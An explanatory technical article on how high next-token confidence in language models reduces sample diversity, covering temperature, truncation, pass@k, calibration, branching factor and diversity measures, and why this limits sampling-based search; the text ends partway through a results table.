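# Why highly confident language models produce less diverse outputs, and how that limits search methods that rely on sampling

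## How a language model's answers are sampled and searched

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Software builds an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Many systems sample dozens or thousands of answers to one question, then vote among them or pick the best. Others score partial answers and use the scores to guide further sampling. These methods often raise success rates considerably in mathematics and programming. The gain depends on the answers being different, but a model can put so much probability on one continuation that a thousand samples are hardly more useful than one. Raising the randomness often adds errors faster than it adds useful alternatives.

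### From scores to text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

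The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports a median answer length of 212 tokens for thirteen open models on grade-school word problems. If every token in an answer of that length had probability 0.98, that exact text would come up in about 1.4% of draws. At 0.999 per token, it would come up in 81%. So a model can be close to certain at nearly every token and still rarely produce the same text twice, though the texts may differ only in wording.

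### Temperature and truncation

The usual control on randomness is the temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the token's probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own distribution comes through unchanged. As T falls towards 0 the top token takes all the probability, and software treats T = 0 as picking the highest-scoring token every time, which is greedy decoding. Above 1 the distribution flattens, and for very large T every token in the vocabulary becomes almost equally likely.

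Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can open with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A, so its answer has probability at most 0.30, while the best answer that opens with B has probability 0.36.

Dividing the logits by T raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a rainbow that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At T = 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, a ratio of about 76 to 1. At T = 3, the ratio drops to its cube root, a little over 4 to 1, with "light" at 34.4% and "sunlight" at 8.1%. The combined probability of all other tokens rises from 0.4% to 57.5%, and most of those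 tokens make no sense there.

Typical temperatures are much lower than 3. La Rosa looked up the defaults in July 2026 and found 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp (a popular program for running open models) and 1.0 in the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most systems also offer truncation, which discards low-ranked tokens before the draw and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Three rules are common:

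- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sets a cut-off at a chosen fraction of the top token's probability and drops every token below it.

La Rosa tested top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, the settings used in earlier work on each rule. For the rainbow sentence at T = 3, min-p at 0.1 removes every candidate with a probability below 3.44%, leaving only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p at 0.9 also keeps "water", "sunshine" and many worse candidates.

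Which tokens top-p and min-p keep depends on whether the software truncates before or after it applies the temperature. In the rainbow sentence, if top-p at 0.95 acts first, on the distribution at T = 1, "light" alone reaches the threshold, and no temperature applied afterwards can bring a second token back. Llama.cpp truncates first by default. In La Rosa's main set of seven models, swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. The order therefore seems to matter little for accuracy in ordinary use, though the comparison did not measure diversity.

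### Voting, selecting and searching

The simplest way to use many samples is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which draws several complete answers and returns the most common final result. Best-of-n draws n complete answers and returns the one that scores highest with a verifier, meaning anything that judges a candidate answer. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) lists unit tests and proof checkers as automatic verifiers, and voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) as fallbacks when no automatic check exists.

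Suppose five solutions to a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, and the right answer is 15. Voting returns 12. Best-of-n returns 15, provided the verifier gives its top score to a solution that ends in 15. Voting needs no verifier, but as the number of samples grows, it settles on the answer the model produces most often. If that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to return it.

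Guided search builds answers step by step, where a step is a short passage of reasoning, and uses scores to choose which partial answers to extend. The scores often come from a process reward model, which is trained to rate the intermediate steps of a solution.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes beam search as a method that keeps K partial answers at a time. The language model proposes M next steps for each, and the search scores all K × M results, keeps the best K, and repeats until the answers are complete.

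Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial answers in rounds. Each round starts at the question and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest sum of its average score and a bonus for having few visits. At the end of that path, the model generates new steps and continues to a complete answer. The search then uses that answer's score to update the average of every step on the path, which guides the choice of branches in later rounds.

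*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant of the visit bonus that is also proportional to the probability the model gives the step. This matters for confident models because a step with a tiny probability gets a tiny bonus, however rarely the search has tried it. Either kind of search can use its scores only to choose among steps the model has proposed.

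### Measuring what repeated sampling can reach

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct (some papers write pass@N). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, on 164 hand-written problems with unit tests. If one sample is correct with probability p, and the draws are independent, then

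pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If p is this probability, a 95% chance of at least one success requires log(0.05) / log(1 − p) samples, rounded up, which is 2, 17 and 598 for the three problems. Repeated sampling can therefore solve problems that a model almost always gets wrong, as long as p is not so close to zero that the number of samples needed becomes impractical.

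Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k needs an estimate. The method of Chen and colleagues is to draw N samples per problem, with N at least as large as k (they drew 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With N = 5, c = 2 and k = 2 there are 10 possible pairs, and 3 of them consist of two wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Putting the observed success rate of 2/5 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.64 instead. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because it in effect returns each sample to the pool after drawing it and can count one failure twice. A benchmark score is the average of the estimate over all problems.

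A high pass@k does not always mean sound reasoning. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) raised the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 on competition problems with integer answers, and a 4-billion-parameter model produced some new correct answers. They checked the reasoning with GPT-5 and found that these were lucky guesses.

### Why pass@k is an upper limit

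Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, while best-of-n also needs a verifier to select a correct one. Pass@k is therefore the accuracy that best-of-n would reach on the same samples with a perfect verifier, and no real verifier can do better.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be wide. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues had tuned further on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem and the unit tests as the verifier, it solved 77.5%. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%, less than a fifth of the improvement achieved with the tests.

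Drawing more samples can even make best-of-n less accurate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score an existing collection of mathematics and programming answers, with 10,000 answers for each problem-model pair. Pass@n rose quickly with n, but best-of-n often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. They explain that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so a large enough sample would include a wrong answer with an extremely high score.

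If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the crossover comes at roughly n = exp(d² / 2s²), where d is the average score of correct answers minus that of wrong answers, and s is the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores minus that of correct answers' scores. With d = 1 and s = 0.4, that is about 23 samples. Real scores only approximately follow bell curves, so the formula is more useful for explaining why the decline happens than for predicting when it happens.

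### Where the distribution comes from

Training decides how the model spreads its probability in the first place. The stages usually run in this order:

- Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the result is the base model.
- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on prompts paired with example answers.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
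- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate its own answers and rewards those that an automatic check finds correct.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and in March 2026 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described it as the dominant method for post-training reasoning models. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took models with 7 and 32 billion parameters through the whole sequence and published a version after each stage, so other researchers can see how each stage changes the outputs. Few developers are this open, and Welleck and colleagues noted that commercial services increasingly withhold next-token probabilities. This is probably one reason why most experiments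 on confidence and diversity use open models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter Codex model was 0.2 when they drew one sample and 0.8 when they drew a hundred. They attributed this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures, which helps because pass@k counts a set of samples as a success if any of them is correct. A verifier gains little from choosing among a hundred near-copies of one solution. Voting, best-of-n and guided search also depend on samples that differ in substance, so they may help less when the model is nearly certain.

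## What confidence and diversity mean, and how each is measured

A model can be nearly certain of its next token, of the whole text it will write, or only of the final result, and one kind of certainty does not imply the others. Diversity also has levels, since a hundred solutions can all differ in wording and still use the same method. Experiments measure confidence and diversity at different levels, so two results that seem to conflict may be about different levels.

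### Confidence in a token, a text and an answer

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its most likely answer or continuation, whether or not that answer or continuation is right. For a single token, it is the largest probability in the softmax output, such as the 98.3% for "light" in the rainbow sentence.

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence over a whole completion by the probability of its greedy completion. Long completions have low probabilities even when every token is close to certain, so they often compare completions by average log-probability per token.

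Confidence in a final answer has to take in every line of reasoning that leads there. For an answer a, it is

P(a | question) = Σ P(y | question)

where the sum runs over all completions y that end in a. Nobody can list them all, but the share of samples that end in a is an estimate of the sum. If 90 of 100 samples end in 42, the estimate is 0.90, with a standard error of 0.03.

A model's most probable solution may not end in its most probable answer. Suppose a model has only four possible solutions to a problem. Greedy decoding returns the one with probability 0.30, which ends in 12. The other three have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and all end in 15, so the model's confidence in 15 is 0.70.

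Some studies instead ask the model to write how likely its answer is to be correct. This "verbalized confidence" is itself generated text, and it may not match any of the probabilities above.

### Confidence, correctness and calibration

Three invented cases show how little confidence alone reveals about the value of more samples:

| Case | Most likely final answer | Probability of the right answer | Result of voting over many samples | Chance of a right answer among 20 samples |
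|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | Right, 0.98 | 0.98 | Right | Almost 100% |
| Confident and wrong | Wrong, 0.98 | 0.001 | Wrong | 2% |
| Hedged, right one time in ten | Wrong, 0.25 | 0.10 | Wrong | 88% |

Voting fails in both of the lower rows. Best-of-n with a good verifier usually succeeds in the hedged case but almost never in the confident and wrong case.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many questions. A model is calibrated if its favoured answer is right on 80% of the questions where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration does not guarantee varied samples. If a model has confidence 0.98 on each of a thousand questions and its favoured answer is right on 980 of them, it is calibrated, but on the other 20 nearly all its samples give the same wrong answer.

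The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) computes it by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. If 60 predictions have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.75, and 40 have confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.50, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

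Proskurina and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B got 71.8% right before tuning and 71.7% after, but the calibration error of its answer probabilities rose from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points. That error rose in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence fell in six of the nine, so whether tuning improved calibration depends on which kind of confidence one measures.

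### Entropy and the effective number of choices

Confidence covers only the top option, while entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely, so exp(H) is an effective number of options. It is 4 for four equally likely tokens and about 2.6 for four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

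Two distributions with the same confidence can have very different entropy. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the effective number of tokens (the exponential of the entropy) is 2. If 50 other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, it is about 14.

The branching factor applies the same idea to a whole answer of N tokens:

B = exp(H(answer) / N)

where H(answer) is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. A regular tree with B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints, so B is the width of a regular tree with as many endpoints as the model effectively has answers.

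### What the branching factor shows

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor for Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, text with forbidden words, and continuations of random strings.

They drew 50 answers per prompt, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. For short answers, they computed the entropy at every position. For longer ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the drawn tokens, which takes much less computation and approaches the average entropy along the same text as the text gets longer. In their tests, the approximation stabilized after about 20 tokens. They then averaged over the answers, took the exponential, and averaged over the prompts to get the branching factor. A branching factor of 1.2 means that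 the typical drawn token had a probability of about 1/1.2, or 0.83.

The absolute values are probably too low. The estimates kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64, because small samples miss rare continuations. Top-p at 0.9 also excludes unlikely alternatives, so the rainbow sentence would count as exactly one choice. Because the values depend on how a model splits text into tokens, comparisons make sense only within a model family.

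The base models' branching factors were roughly 2 to 5 times those of their post-trained versions. An appendix gives averages of about 12 for the base models and 1.2 for the post-trained ones, but the main text reports that tenfold gap only for the beginning of the output. The branching factor tended to fall as an answer went on. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that includes the same study, plots this decline for Llama-3-70B on a scale of about 2.5 to 15 for the base model and about 1.1 to 1.5 for the post-trained one.

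The decline also appeared in base models and even on random strings, so post-training is not its only cause. When Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. They conclude that a model narrows its options by conditioning on what it has already written, and that post-training determines how low the branching factor starts and how fast it drops.

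In a further experiment, a small post-trained model supplied single words whenever the base model was unsure. A few of these words near the start quickly reduced the base model's branching factor, which suggests that low-branching paths already exist in the base model and that post-training steers it towards them.

When a model has few plausible tokens to choose from, decoding settings should matter less. Yang's thesis tests this on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, using temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 and top-p values of 0.9 and 1.0. Accuracy typically changed by less than 10% for post-trained models and by up to 31% for base models.

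Yang, Li and Holtzman also measured how much the accuracy of majority voting varied between sets of samples at temperature 0.6. The two DeepSeek models in the table are Llama models trained further on long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation, one sample | Standard deviation, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 27.78 | 9.23 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.37 | 5.12 |
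| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.34 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 36.41 | 14.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.54 | 12.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.10 | 9.14 |

Among models of the same size, those with a lower branching factor give more consistent results. Accuracy may explain some of this, since a model that is nearly always right also varies little.

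In the last experiment, Yang, Li and Holtzman cut off answers from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled a new continuation. Accuracy dropped substantially in both cases, and more after 200 tokens. They infer that the model settles into a path, that leaving it late is harmful, and that parallel sampling should therefore branch early.

That inference is less certain than the measurements. If an opening and its continuation are both sampled from the same model at the same settings, the result is an ordinary sample, so redrawing the continuation should not by itself lower average accuracy. The drop must come from another difference, such as the settings or a requirement that the new path diverge from the old one. The experiment also did not force the model to choose a token other than its most likely one, so it does not measure how much a single unlikely token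 lowers accuracy.

### Wording, meaning and approach

Even a branching factor as low as 1.2 allows 1.2^100, or about 83 million, effective strings over 100 tokens. If they were equally likely, a thousand samples would have less than a 1% chance of containing the same text twice. But samples with different text could still all solve the problem in the same way.

The kind of difference one counts therefore matters. Wording is the exact text. Meaning is what the text asserts, so "x is at least 3" and "x ≥ 3" are different wordings with one meaning. An approach is the high-level method of a solution. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as using different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry.

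*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a school competition problem that can be solved in more than one way. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers of 8, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? One approach counts the towers for each colour of missing cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another places the leftover cube on top, which turns each tower into exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9! / (2! 3! 4!) = 1,260.

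The boundaries between approaches are partly a matter of judgement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat a solution with generating functions as the same approach as the split by colour, because it encodes the same cases in algebra. Another mathematician might count it separately.

The branching factor measures only the spread of probability over tokens, not how much the resulting texts differ. Yang, Li and Holtzman illustrate this with two hypothetical distributions. If a model splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms with almost identical continuations, the branching factor is 2 even though the samples hardly differ. If it gives 0.99 to one token and 0.01 to another that leads to a completely different text, the branching factor is close to 1 even though the rare sample is the interesting one.

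The branching factor also does not show where the choices occur. Two equally likely options at each of two steps give a branching factor of 2, and so do four equally likely options at the first step and only one at the second.

### Measuring differences between samples

The simplest diversity measures compare wording. One common measure is the share of distinct word pairs in a text. Another, Self-BLEU, scores how much each sample overlaps with the others in short word sequences. Both take little compute, but both can change a lot when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.

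Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. A separate neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of samples, which rises more and more slowly as variety grows. If the samples fall into m equally common groups, with identical texts within each group and completely dissimilar texts in different groups, the score is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

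The effective number of categories keeps growing as samples spread evenly over more categories. It equals exp(H), where H is the entropy of the category frequencies, and ecologists use it to count species. If 97 of 100 solutions share one approach and three others appear once each, the plain count is 4 and the effective number is about 1.2. Someone must first sort the samples into categories, and the measure treats all categories as equally different from one another, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out.

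The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, needs no categories. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n samples, with 1 for identical and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four samples that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, have eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so their Vendi score is 2. Two samples with similarity 0.9 have eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.05, and a score of about 1.2. The meaning of the score depends on the similarity function. If the function responds to phrasing, the score is an effective number of phrasings.

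*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets whose order of diversity was known. The datasets differed in the number of categories, how evenly the texts were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the true order roughly halved on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the correlation averaged 0.77 for the Vendi score and reached 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings. No measure isolated any one of the three properties, and some results changed with the embedding model.

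Diversity is easier to measure among Wikipedia sentences on different topics than among solutions to one mathematics problem. Lee and colleagues asked 17 annotators to judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two annotators judged each of 80 pairs, drawn from 20 problems, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Distances in wording and embeddings were sometimes high for pairs that used the same approach and low for pairs that used different ones.

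Lee and colleagues found two causes. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and answer formatting, whatever their approach. The median word overlap was 61%. Second, small paraphrases, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach, and its judgements matched the human labels on 85% of pairs of solutions. Tested against these groups, existing measures were good at distinguishing one approach from two but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Lee and colleagues instead count approaches directly, as the expected number of distinct groups among N correct solutions. On problems they had selected for having at least three workable approaches,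 16 correct solutions from the base model Qwen2.5-7B covered about two approaches on average.

Counting only correct solutions also keeps errors from inflating the diversity score. An arithmetic slip changes the wording, the embedding and often the final answer, so most measures count it as added diversity even though it adds nothing useful. Friedman and Dieng likewise advise using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality.

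### Higher confidence with mixed effects on wording

Even two measures of wording can move in opposite directions. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each question and selected answer, before and after instruction tuning. The table gives their results on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. Answer entropy here runs from 0 to 1. The last column is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so higher values mean more varied explanations.

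| Model | Answer entropy | Distinct word pairs | Difference between explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.268 → 0.076 | 0.751 → 0.717 | 0.734 → 0.654 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.736 → 0.268 | 0.719 → 0.750 | 0.833 → 0.745 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.362 → 0.216 | 0.709 → 0.731 | 0.814 → 0.773 |

On all three benchmarks, tuning made all three models more confident, as measured by lower answer entropy, and made their explanations more alike. The share of distinct word pairs fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark but rose in the other three, including some with Mistral and some with Llama.

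Explanations can contain more distinct word pairs and still become more alike. For example, five copies of one unrepetitive explanation each contain many distinct word pairs, but they overlap completely. Differences in length or in the chosen answer do not explain the split between the two measures. On questions where both versions of a model picked the same answer, and with explanations cut to equal length, distinct word pairs still rose for Mistral and Llama while the explanations became more alike.

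Higher confidence went with less variation between samples in this study, which tested only three fairly small models. It measured only differences in wording, so it doesn't show whether the number of approaches changed.

### When low diversity is harmless, and what search needs

Low diversity is not always a defect. If every sample adds 17 and 25 in columns and gets 42, using a second method would not improve the answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman make the same point about arithmetic and factual questions, where a low branching factor may just mean that the model has concentrated its probability on the right answer.

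Models can also be accurate but narrow on harder problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave 80 competition problems to four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models solved between 95% and 100% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for as many approaches as possible, they each produced between 110 and 184 valid ones in total, compared with 217 in a collection of human solutions. The comparison favours the humans, since the collection pools many people's work and each model answered once. But on 20 of the problems, the strongest model had still found only 39 of 55 human approaches after three runs. This narrowness barely reduced accuracy. Asking for variety did reduce Claude's accuracy, since it solved eight problems only when asked for a single solution and one only when asked for several.

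When a model's favoured method fails, drawing more samples helps only if some of them use a different method, rather than the same method in different words. Suppose a problem has a tempting method that never works and a less obvious one that works half the time. If the model tries the less obvious method in 2% of samples, each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, and 16 samples have about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. If it tries that method in 20% of samples, the chance over 16 samples rises to about 81%.

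Search therefore needs variation in approach, specifically towards approaches that can succeed where the tempting method fails. If that method worked 90% of the time instead, the same shift from 2% to 20% would lower single-sample accuracy from about 0.89 to 0.82, and 16 samples would almost certainly contain a correct answer even without the shift.

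## Why a higher temperature restores little useful diversity

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied by making unlikely tokens more likely, including any that lead to a different approach. But the temperature formula depends only on the logits, so it boosts an unlikely token that leads to a good answer no more than an equally unlikely one that leads to nonsense. In most contexts, far more of the unlikely tokens lead to nonsense.

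### The arithmetic of a single step

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 21 to 1 at T = 1.5 and about 10 to 1 at T = 2. If these were the only two tokens, the rarer one's share of draws would rise from 1% to 4.5% at T = 1.5 and 9% at T = 2.

A real vocabulary has many more tokens. Suppose the top token has probability 0.99, one valid alternative has 0.009, and 100,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. A temperature of T = 1.5 raises each probability to the power 2/3, which gives 0.993 for the top token, 0.043 for the alternative and 0.0000046 for each invalid token, or 0.464 for all the invalid tokens combined. Dividing by the total of about 1.5 gives the third row of this table.

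| Temperature | Top token | Valid alternative | All invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 96.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.2% | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| 2.0 | 9.0% | 0.9% | 90.2% |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 roughly triples the alternative's probability but multiplies that of the invalid tokens by about 300. At T = 2, the alternative's probability has fallen back to its value at T = 1, and it does not exceed 3% at any temperature.

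The tail gains so much because of its size. A group of n equally likely tokens with total probability m has, before rescaling, the weight

n^(1 − 1/T) × m^(1/T).

At T = 1.5, the factor n^(1 − 1/T) is 1 for a single token and about 46 for 100,000 tokens.

Small error rates also compound over a long answer. If 100 steps all looked like this one, about 90% of answers would contain no invalid token at T = 1, compared with only 12% at T = 1.2. The numbers are invented, and a real tail is neither flat nor entirely invalid, but a 2% error rate per token is too high for a long derivation.

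Making each token more random can reduce the diversity of complete answers. Suppose token A, with probability 0.9, leads to 100 equally likely answers, and token B, with probability 0.1, leads to one. At T = 1, the effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy) is about 87. At T = 2, token B's probability rises to 0.25, and the effective number falls to about 55.

### What truncation does to the alternative

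Truncation should make higher temperatures safe by removing the tail, but it can remove the valid alternative too.

In the worked step, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the top token at T = 1, because that token's probability of 0.99 already exceeds the threshold. Applying a temperature of 1.2 before top-p doesn't change this, since the top token still has about 96%. At T = 1.5, the two valid tokens total only 69%, so top-p has to include about 84,000 invalid tokens to reach 95%. Top-p keeps exactly the two valid tokens only between about T = 1.23 and T = 1.27, and even in that range sampling picks the alternative about 2% of the time. The user sets one temperature for the whole answer, but a step with a different tail would have a different range, or none.

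Min-p at 0.05 does much better here if the sampler applies temperature first. From about T = 1.6, the alternative has more than a twentieth of the top token's probability, so min-p keeps it, while every invalid token stays far below that threshold. At T = 3, the alternative gets 17% of draws and the invalid tokens get none. Top-k with k = 2 gives the same result. If min-p comes first, as in llama.cpp, it removes the alternative before temperature can raise its probability.

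So the right cutoff can make a high temperature usable. But this example is easy, partly because the two valid tokens rank first and second, with a wide gap below them. In real distributions, valid tokens can rank much lower.

### Valid tokens far down the ranking

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 language models to find out how much of the loss of diversity comes from the ranking of tokens and how much from the way probability is spread over them. They define validity as the total probability of all valid answers. Diversity is the effective number of valid answers as a share of all valid answers:

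diversity = exp(H) / |V|

where |V| is the number of valid answers and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Both measures run from 0 to 1. In the worked step, which has two valid options, going from T = 1 to T = 1.5 lowers validity from 0.999 to 0.69. Diversity rises only from 0.53 to 0.59, on a scale where always choosing the same option would score 0.5.

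A token is valid if at least one valid answer continues from it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues then define two properties of a next-token distribution, neither of which is the calibration that compares confidence with accuracy:

- **Order calibration**: every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid token.
- **Shape calibration**: each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it.

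Suppose a model is asked to name a random US state, and its first token is always the first word of the name. Four of the 50 states begin with "New", so shape calibration requires a probability of 8% for "New" and 2% for "Texas". It also requires a probability of zero for every invalid token, which a softmax can only approach.

In story writing, nobody can list all the valid tokens, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues estimated which ones were valid. They forced the model to continue with a chosen token, let it finish the text greedily, and used Qwen3.5-35B to score the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. A token counted as valid if all three scores were at least 9. The table shows some results for a story whose first token was "In", with the overall score in the last column.

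| Rank of the next token | How the story began | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045" | 10 |
| 43 | "Inedible" | 8 |
| 201 | "In Obsidian City" | 10 |
| 208 | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 10,002 | "In Eco-Station 42" | 10 |
| 23,606 | "In gone" | 7 |
| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

A cutoff that keeps "Obsidian" but stops before rank 208 still excludes Eco-Station 42. Loosening it enough to include Eco-Station 42 also lets in thousands of tokens like the one that produced "Ineeded".

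Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the trade-off by computing precision and recall for each cutoff. Precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. At one step of a story, they moved the cutoff from rank 1 to rank 80,000. Precision dropped sharply near the top of the list, while recall was still rising slowly far down it. They then examined three consecutive steps with 100 candidate tokens at each, or a million branches, and repeated this for ten prompts and starting points. Even the best possible cutoffs lost either precision or recall, and the trade-off worsened with each step.

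Across nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the overall trade-off between precision and recall improved slightly with size, but recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and did not rise steadily.

The judge's mistakes probably exaggerate how mixed the valid and invalid tokens are, and they leave the true extent of the mixing uncertain. On 100 texts, its valid-or-invalid labels matched human labels 81% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 73%. If a model ranked 50 valid tokens first and only invalid ones after them, a judge that mislabelled 19% of tokens at random would reject about ten of the 50 and accept roughly 15,000 of the next 80,000. A perfectly ordered ranking would then look mixed. Greedy completion is a smaller problem, since sampling ten continuations per token gave nearly the same curves. The mixing is still real, because some examples are clear without a judge. A story could obviously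 begin in Obsidian City or Darth Vader's castle.

### How much a perfect filter would add

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested how much diversity a perfect filter would recover. Their oracle filter samples only from tokens labelled valid at the first two steps and then generates normally. For the ordinary methods, they tried many combinations of temperature and cutoff and reported the most diverse combination whose validity was at least 0.8. Higher embedding diversity and lower Self-BLEU mean more varied samples.

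| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
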